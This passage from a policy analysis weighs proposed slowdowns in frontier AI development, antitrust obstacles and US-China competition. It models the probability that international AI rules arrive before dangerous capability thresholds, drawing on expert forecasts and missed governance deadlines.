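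Companies could slow down together, but American antitrust law restricts agreements between competitors to limit what they produce. In September, Amodei said some useful forms of coordination were legally challenging and would need government support. The heads of OpenAI, xAI and Google DeepMind publicly backed his essay on the day it came out, while Nvidia's Jensen Huang had dissented two days earlier (Parekh, 2026, in *'All Together Now' in AI*).

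Six days after the essay, chatbot subscribers sued Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceXAI. According to the Associated Press, they allege that the leaders' public support for slowing AI development amounted to an illegal agreement. Amodei had asked the government for a narrow antitrust waiver for safety talks, while Altman had said safety work didn't need to wait for one. For *AI & Antitrust*, published in November, the US Chamber of Commerce asked antitrust experts about the issue. Most opposed a formal exemption but welcomed guidance from regulators.

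The lawsuit fits the pauses poorly because OpenAI and Anthropic each decided on their own. A shared ceiling like the one Altman and Brockman propose would be much more vulnerable to such a suit. A law setting the ceiling would largely remove that risk, since companies would be obeying the government instead of agreeing with one another. Governments can also act quickly when they want to. By Parekh's account, the US government took Anthropic's best models off the market for twenty days in June. That stopped customers from using the models but did not limit training.

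Legislation would also answer Karpf (2026), who doubts in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that the industry should police itself. Karpf points out that Anthropic is winning the race it wants to slow and is preparing to sell shares to the public. A company in the lead could benefit from a slowdown that preserved everyone's current position, even if its concern about safety were sincere.

### Would China catch up?

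Amodei estimates that American companies' models are rarely more than 6 to 12 months ahead of Chinese ones. A slowdown in the United States alone could erase that lead within a year.

One reply is that China would slow down too. Lifland and colleagues point out that Chinese companies would have less capable American models to learn from and worse algorithms to steal. This effect should grow as the gap closes, because a follower can copy only what the leader has already built. Chinese companies could still make progress on their own.

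Parrack (2026), in *Can the US Afford to Pace the Frontier?*, argues that the important American advantage over China is about nine times as much AI computing power, rather than a few months' lead in research. As AI does more of the research, computing power increasingly substitutes for researchers. Parrack considers three ways this advantage could fail: China might pool its chips when American companies do not, export controls might stop working, or the United States might lose its lead by accident. The first could make a large difference, because if five American companies shared the country's computing power equally, each would have only 1.8 times as much as a pooled Chinese effort.

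Lifland does not think the American lead is enough. In his view, making the risk very small would take many years of slowdown, so China would probably have to take part. He would pause AI research as soon as possible to show Beijing that the United States is serious, then try to negotiate an international slowdown. Amodei calls a pause "infeasible and undesirable". Their disagreement is largely about how long it will take to learn to build safe superintelligence. An American slowdown might be enough if that takes a year or two, but not if it takes a decade.

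### The case against slowing down

Slower progress delays benefits as well as harms. Amodei thinks AI could cure most major diseases in the next five to ten years. If he is right, delaying those cures by a year would lead to many more deaths. A cap on capabilities research would reduce this harm somewhat because people could keep using existing models. In Larsen and Dean's example of a slowdown, the share of computing power used to serve customers rises from 19% to 51%. But cures that depend on better models would still come later.

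*Putting Pacing Into Practice* (Leicht, 2026) warns that halting progress and then resuming from a worse position would be a blunder. Leicht is more sympathetic to pacing, in which society chooses a speed it can handle, but complains that nobody has defined it. A badly designed limit could end the United States' lead without making anyone safer.

Critics on the other side think the companies have offered too little. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) compares the 14-day wait to driving through fog near the Grand Canyon at 85 km/h instead of 90. Häggström optimistically assumes that the dangerous stretch lasts six model generations, so the waits would total 84 days.

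### What a useful slowdown would need

Amodei thinks an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk if companies spent it on alignment. He thought a pause made little sense in 2023 because the models were too weak to teach researchers much. The reasoning is different for governance because diplomats can start negotiating before dangerous models exist, and they lose time every year they wait.

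The length of the slowdown should therefore depend on the rule. A few months might be enough for the United States and China to agree on which incidents to report. A treaty with working verification needs at least five years, by the earlier estimate. Larsen and Dean expect their cap to provide only one year. They think this would probably not be enough to prevent an AI takeover and want governments to use the time to set up a more durable system.

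If the cap began in January 2027 and delayed dangerous capabilities by twelve months, eight of those months would pass before UN negotiations under the Compact review could start in September. The existing talks between Washington and Beijing could start work on the text sooner.

So far, the companies have used their pauses to improve their own security and containment. OpenAI's new controls show that one company can get results in as little as eleven days, and such controls matter most for preventing loss of control. But none of the pauses was tied to a negotiation. A slowdown meant to give international rules more time would have to cover every leading developer, include audits that rivals trust, and start with a draft agreement already prepared.

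A slowdown would also need a condition for ending. If it ended on a fixed date, a government that disliked the rule could wait it out. If it lasted until the rule took effect but covered only American companies, China would gain by delaying the talks. Both countries would have a reason to finish the talks only if both had to slow down.

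## Estimating the probability that rules arrive in time

One formula can combine the speed of AI progress, the speed of diplomacy and the tolerable lag into a probability that rules arrive in time. It treats the dates of the rule and the dangerous capability as random because both are unknown. The inputs here are illustrative, and readers can substitute their own.

### Deriving the formula

The calculation needs three numbers:

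- $g$, the yearly rate at which the rule arrives. If a treaty takes six years on average, $g$ is 1/6, which means a chance of about 15% in any one year.
- $c$, the yearly rate at which a frontier model crosses the capability threshold. If that takes two years on average, $c$ is 1/2, or about 39% in any one year.
- $\tau$, the tolerable lag $L$ measured in years.

A rule is late only if the threshold comes first and the rule then fails to arrive within $\tau$ years. With constant rates, the chance that the threshold comes first is $c/(c+g)$. In this example the threshold's rate is three times the treaty's, so it comes first three times out of four. A constant rate also means that the wait so far has no bearing on the wait still to come, so the chance that the treaty is still missing $\tau$ years after the crossing is $e^{-g\tau}$. Multiplying the two gives the chance of being late, so

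$$P(\text{in time}) = 1 - \frac{c}{c+g}\,e^{-g\tau}.$$

If the rule has to be in place when the threshold is crossed ($\tau = 0$), the treaty has a 25% chance of arriving in time. With a tolerable lag of half a year, the chance rises to 31%, and with five years, to 67%.

These figures are too high, because a constant rate gives the treaty some chance of arriving next month, before anyone has drafted it. Adding a minimum time $m$ fixes this. Let $d = \tau - m$. If $d$ is zero or more, it simply replaces $\tau$ in the formula. If $d$ is negative, the threshold has to stay uncrossed for $|d|$ years before the treaty has any chance, and

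$$P(\text{in time}) = \frac{g}{c+g}\,e^{-c|d|}.$$

Adding a one-year minimum for drafting and ratification to the six years lowers the probability from 25% to about 15%. If the six years already include that minimum, the probability is 17%. The second formula also covers negative tolerable lags, such as those for loss of control.

Some instruments are quicker than treaties. The EU's code of practice for general-purpose models took 22 months from the start of drafting to the date the Commission could enforce the underlying legal duties, so two years is a reasonable average to assume for a code or an incident-reporting agreement. The convention that followed Chernobyl took six months, which can serve as the minimum.

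| Tolerable lag | Treaty, no minimum | Treaty, one-year minimum | Quicker instrument, no minimum | Quicker instrument, six-month minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1 year | 15% | 9% | 30% | 24% |
| 0 | 25% | 15% | 50% | 39% |
| 6 months | 31% | 19% | 61% | 50% |
| 5 years | 67% | 61% | 96% | 95% |

The quicker instrument is more likely to arrive in time in every row, but it also has to prevent harm once it arrives. With the minimums included, a code is the better choice for short-lag harms if it prevents at least 39% as much harm as the treaty would. At a tolerable lag of five years, that threshold rises to about 65%, because the treaty has more time to arrive.

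### Which input moves the answer most

The next table shows the effect of halving and doubling one input at a time, starting from the treaty with a one-year minimum. Before any change, the probability that rules arrive in time is 19% if the tolerable lag is six months and 61% if it is five years.

| Input | Lag of 6 months: halved | Lag of 6 months: doubled | Lag of 5 years: halved | Lag of 5 years: doubled |
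|---|---|---|---|---|
| Average wait for the treaty (6 years) | 31% | 11% | 84% | 39% |
| Average time to the threshold (2 years) | 9% | 35% | 56% | 69% |
| Tolerable lag | 17% | 25% | 42% | 83% |
| Minimum time for the treaty (1 year) | 25% | 12% | 65% | 55% |

The choice of harm matters more than almost any of these changes. Raising the tolerable lag from six months to five years adds 42 percentage points to the probability that rules arrive in time. For misuse and cyberattacks, where the tolerable lag is a few months, the next most important input is the date of the threshold. Doubling the time to the threshold adds 16 points, while halving the wait for the treaty adds only 12. For slow social harms, the speed of diplomacy matters far more than the speed of AI.

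This lets us estimate how much the slowdowns that AI companies have proposed would help. Larsen and Dean's cap on research computing power would delay dangerous capabilities by about a year. If diplomats worked throughout that year, the delay would offset the one-year minimum and raise the chance at $\tau = 0$ from 15% to 25%. Anthropic's six-week pause in pretraining, which the AI Futures Project expects to delay those capabilities by two or three days, would add less than a tenth of a percentage point.

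If a model has already crossed the threshold, $c$ drops out and the chance that rules arrive in time becomes $1 - e^{-g(\tau - m)}$, or zero if the minimum $m$ is longer than the tolerable lag $\tau$. A treaty would then have no chance of arriving in time for a harm with a six-month tolerable lag, and a 49% chance for one with a five-year lag. METR's reviewers thought it plausible that a model had already crossed the threshold for automating AI research.

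### What the model gets wrong

The shape of the uncertainty about $c$ matters little. A constant chance of crossing the threshold each year looks unrealistic because capability grows fairly steadily. But if a model crosses it exactly two years from now, the treaty with a one-year minimum still has about a 15% chance of arriving in time at $\tau = 0$.

The treaty side is worse. A treaty has to pass through several steps in order, and each step competes with the threshold. If the steps take $\mu_1, \mu_2, \dots$ years on average, the chance that all of them finish before the threshold is

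$$\frac{1}{1+c\mu_1}\times\frac{1}{1+c\mu_2}\times\cdots$$

Judging by the twelve treaties compared earlier, talks on frontier AI would open in about four years, agreeing a text would take another 2.7 years, and entry into force 1.7 more. That totals 8.4 years, so the six years used as an illustration is optimistic. If we treat these medians as averages, the chance that rules arrive in time is about 8%, roughly half the simple model's figure. *How long will reaching a risk awareness moment and CHARTS*, a report written under the Bristol AI Safety Centre, divides the problem in much the same way, asking whether governments will have a "risk awareness moment" soon enough for an agreement still to reduce the risk of extinction.

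A constant rate implies that every treaty eventually arrives, but some never do. The simplest correction is to multiply the probability by the share of comparable talks that succeed. If that share is 60%, as assumed earlier, a 15% probability becomes 9%.

The independence assumption is the hardest to fix, because the same disaster can speed up diplomacy and reveal that a model has crossed the threshold. How much disasters help rules arrive in time depends on how often they happen and when.

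Existing forecasts can help estimate how often AI disasters will happen. The Forecasting Research Institute regularly surveys AI experts and superforecasters, people with strong records in forecasting contests. Its *Forecasting Major Risks from AI* (2026) reports both groups' forecasts for an AI-driven event that kills at least 50 people or causes $100 billion in damage. The median expert gave such an event a 62% chance by 2050 and, if it happens at all, a 50% chance that it happens by 2035. Multiplying the two gives about 31% by 2035, or around 4% a year.

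Suppose such an event cuts the average wait for a treaty from six years to two. If it has nothing to do with the threshold, the chance at $\tau = 0$ rises only from 25% to 26%, because the threshold will probably come first. If crossing the threshold causes a disaster immediately, the chance at a six-month lag rises from 31% to 42%. If the disaster comes six months after the crossing, that lag has already run out and the chance does not rise. A one-year minimum wait for a treaty also removes the gain at a six-month lag, however angry the public is. Crises help most with harms that allow a long lag. At a five-year lag, an immediate disaster would raise the chance from 67% to 94%.

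Fast AI progress could also make governments less willing to accept limits, since each would have more to lose by falling behind. The model doesn't include this effect, and nobody has good data for adding it.

### Published forecasts

The closest published match to the treaty estimate is on Metaculus, a website that combines its users' forecasts. *Will the US and China be party to any AI regulation treaty* (2024) opened on 12 March and requires a treaty that "controls or monitors AI development". The community put the chance at 19% by 2030, 30% by 2035 and 40% by 2040. An earlier Metaculus reading was almost the same, and another, from 22 forecasters, was a little lower at 16% and 25%.

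A 30% chance by 2035 implies an average wait of about 22 years, far longer than six. With that wait, the basic formula gives 8% at $\tau = 0$, the same as the step-by-step estimate, and 27% at five years. The agreement is encouraging but may be partly luck, because the crowd is small and the question would count a treaty that only monitored AI, even though such a treaty might not prevent much harm.

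The forecasts depend heavily on how the question is worded. Metaculus' *Will any AI regulation treaty that controls or monitors AI development* asks whether the two countries will sign such a treaty, which they can do without ratifying it. Its 19 forecasters gave 35% by 2030 and 59% by 2035, against 20% and 30% on the "party to" question at roughly the same time. If both sets of forecasts are right, a treaty the two countries sign by 2035 has only about a 50% chance of binding both of them by then. That fits the American record of signing treaties without ratifying them, though with groups this small the difference could be due to chance.

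*Governing rapid technological change*, a Policy Delphi on European AI governance, was published in 2025 but dates from mid-2024. Of the 203 experts invited, 29 took part, 22 in the first round and 19 in the second. In the first round, 81% thought it likely or very likely that AI would develop "too fast for governments to keep up, resulting in regulatory gaps" over the next ten years. Although 86% called robust global instruments desirable, only 28% thought them likely or very likely by the end of the decade, while 36% were neutral and 37% thought them unlikely. The 28% represents about six of the 22 respondents, and "likely" has no agreed numerical meaning, so the result can't be used directly in the formula. The panel also rated the UN well below standards bodies and other international agreements as a place for cooperation.

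The Council on Foreign Relations (CFR), an American foreign policy think tank, ran a larger and more recent survey. Brandt and Segal's *How Experts Think AI Will Change the Global Balance of Power* reports 362 responses, 237 of them complete, collected between 30 April and 16 June 2026. Respondents rated how coherent AI governance would be in 2035 on a scale from 0 to 100. At the coherent end, "all major countries adhere to common rules with enforcement mechanisms", and at the other, each major country runs its own system. The median score was 29 and the mean 32, and more than 80% of respondents gave a score below 50.

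The score of 29 is a position on a scale, not a 29% chance of coherent rules. A respondent who was certain of weak but real cooperation could give the same score as one who saw a small chance of a strong regime. The sample is also skewed. CFR recruited its own members and those of partner institutes, 84% of those who gave a location were based in North America, and 41% of those who gave an age were 65 or older.

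Brandt and Segal write in *CFR Surveyed 350 Experts About AI's Future. Here Are the Takeaways* that more than 70% of respondents consider a serious accident the most likely trigger for change, but this overstates the survey's findings. In the full results, more than 70% said that a binding treaty or a serious accident would push governance towards coherence. When asked for the most likely route to a binding multilateral agreement, the largest group chose a bilateral deal between the United States and China.

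From 19 May to 10 June 2026, the Forecasting Research Institute surveyed experts on a more modest step, whether the United States, the United Kingdom or the EU will restrict the initial public release of an AI system on safety grounds. The median expert gave this a 25% chance by 2028, 50% by 2030 and 75% by 2034. A 50% chance by 2030 implies an average wait of about six years. The illustrative inputs allow about as long for an entire treaty, which is another reason to think those inputs are generous.

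On 12 June, two days after the survey closed, the US government suspended foreign access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5. The order did not count under the question's wording because the models had already been released. Forecasters who expected an early restriction cited the EU's enforcement powers, which began in August, while those who expected a late one argued that companies' own restraint substitutes for government action.

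Forecasts can also test the assumption about $c$. Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey run from 20 April to 11 May. The median expert gave an 80% chance that most of the panel will agree before 2100 that artificial general intelligence exists and, if so, expected this in 2050, while superforecasters expected it in 2047. Under the survey's demanding definition, the system must outperform a professional at the 90th percentile on at least 90% of the useful non-physical tasks in every mainly non-physical occupation, and cost no more than five times as much.

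If that were the relevant threshold, the average time to reach it would be about 35 years, and the treaty with a one-year minimum would have an 83% chance of arriving in time. But a model could help someone make a virus long before it outperformed the best lawyers and accountants, so the dates for harms with short tolerable lags should be much earlier.

The panel has also underestimated progress on nearer questions. The median expert expected the longest task that a model completes with 80% reliability (its 80% horizon) to reach 3.4 hours by the end of 2026. On 8 May, before the survey closed, METR put an early version of Claude Mythos at 3 hours and 6 minutes. The median expert expected models to reach eight hours in 2030. If the 80% horizon doubles every 131 days, as METR estimated for the 50% horizon, models would reach eight hours around November 2026. A forecaster who takes $c$ from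 surveys should probably shorten the time to the threshold.

Two smaller exercises add little to these numbers. Participants at a workshop held by Metaculus and the Future of Life Institute (FLI), a nonprofit concerned with AI risk, were pessimistic about a treaty involving the United States and China. The organisers advise against treating the results as authoritative because only five or six of the around 20 participants forecast each question. The other exercise looks ahead to 2027 and describes three possible futures: governments respond quickly after a crisis, institutions lag behind, or regions diverge. Such scenarios are useful for planning but hard to score, since real events usually contain some of each.

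### Deadlines and what happened to them

Two campaigns set the end of 2026 as the date for international rules on AI, and both will miss it.

The older target concerns autonomous weapons. In his 2023 policy brief *A New Agenda for Peace*, Guterres recommended that states "conclude, by 2026, a legally binding instrument" to prohibit some of them, according to Stop Killer Robots, a coalition campaigning for a ban. That October, he and the president of the Red Cross asked leaders to open negotiations and finish them by 2026, according to UN News' *UN and Red Cross call for restrictions on autonomous weapon systems* (2023). Guterres repeated the date on 12 May 2025 in *Lethal Autonomous Weapon System 'Politically Unacceptable, Morally Repugnant and Should Be Banned'*.

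Negotiations on a binding text have not begun. *'Killer robots'* (2026), a Reuters story in The News International, reports that about 100 countries wanted binding rules at the November conference in Geneva, while the United States, Russia and Israel opposed them. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC, 2026) regretted that the conference had not agreed a "clear and immediate negotiation mandate". A diplomat from a country that favours new law called the outcome disappointing but said it "could have been much worse".

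The target was unrealistic from the start. It allowed about three and a half years, and a typical treaty takes 2.7 years from the opening of talks to an agreed text. To meet the target, states would have had to open formal talks within about nine months, after discussing the subject for nine years without doing so.

The Global Call for AI Red Lines, published in September 2025, set an even tighter deadline of fifteen months. More than 200 prominent people, including former heads of state and Nobel laureates, urged governments to agree on red lines that were operational, "with robust enforcement mechanisms", by the end of 2026. With less than a month to go, governments have no agreement or draft.

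Both dates were demands based on how soon Guterres and the campaigners thought the rules were needed, so missing them doesn't show that anyone forecast badly. The missed dates still matter for estimating $g$, because prominent support and a public date were not enough to open talks. Other deadlines in AI governance have had mixed results.

| Task | Deadline | Outcome |
|---|---|---|
| Binding rules on autonomous weapons | End of 2026 | More talks until 2028 |
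| International red lines with enforcement | End of 2026 | No draft |
| Governments' shared thresholds for severe risks, planned in Seoul | February 2025 | Never set |
| Companies' safety frameworks, promised in Seoul | February 2025 | Twelve companies have published one, against twenty signatories |
| EU code of practice for general-purpose AI | May 2025 | Ten weeks late |
| ISO/IEC 42001 on AI management | August 2023 | 114 days late |
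| First harmonised standard for the AI Act | August 2025 | About 14 months late |

The last three tasks finished between ten weeks and 14 months late. In each, a body with a procedure and a staff could complete the work without the agreement of rival great powers. The first three tasks in the table required governments to accept limits on themselves or their companies, and none has produced a rule. Seven cases that happened to attract attention can't establish a base rate, but they suggest forecasting the two groups differently. For a standard or code with a timetable, a forecaster can add a few months to a year to the official date. For a limit that needs great-power consent, the official date is almost useless, and the forecast should start from the hazard rate.

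### Signs that should change the estimate

The absence of a treaty is weak evidence in the short run. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to an average wait of six years and one of 22. After three more years without a treaty, the weight on six years should fall only from 50% to 41%. Earlier steps are more informative, and several have dates:

- **A joint text from Washington and Beijing.** Trump and Xi are due to meet in Miami in mid-December 2026. According to AI Safety in China's *China-US launch AI dialogue. Chinese experts are cautiously optimistic*, their agreement in May to hold talks promised to end a two-year freeze. The previous dialogue took place in May 2024, six months before the two governments' understanding on nuclear weapons. A written text by spring 2027 would justify a shorter average wait for a quick instrument.
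- **A UN mandate to negotiate.** The common understandings due in May 2027 could call for one, and the General Assembly could grant it from September. If talks opened while the threshold was still two years away on average, the step-by-step estimate would jump from 8% to 23%. An agreed text would take it to 54%.
- **Ratification by the United States or China** of any binding AI agreement, even a weak one. It would be stronger evidence than another signature.
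- **A government that blocks a frontier model before release.** The Forecasting Research Institute's panel gives this a 25% chance by 2028, so an earlier case would suggest that governments are moving faster than experts expect.
- **Membership of China's proposed World AI Cooperation Organization**, which Brookings' *A summer of AI summits reveals a widening US-China divide* reports Beijing is still building. A body without the United States could not limit most closed frontier models. It could still agree on rules for open-weight models, since the leading ones are Chinese.
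- **Inspection work that starts early**, such as a registry of new AI chips that both countries accept. It would shorten the wait for a verified treaty without changing the date of the text.
- **Faster capability growth.** If Epoch's index rose by 28 points in a year instead of 14, halving the time to the threshold would cut the treaty's chance at a six-month lag from 19% to 9%.
- **A credible report that a model has crossed a threshold**, from a developer, METR or a government institute. From then on, only the tolerable lag remains, and a treaty that needs at least a year cannot help with most forms of misuse.
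- **A serious accident.** Forecasters should find out which capability caused it before raising $g$. If an ordinary model was misused, governments may have gained time to act. If the cause was an ability no earlier model had, part of the tolerable lag has already gone.
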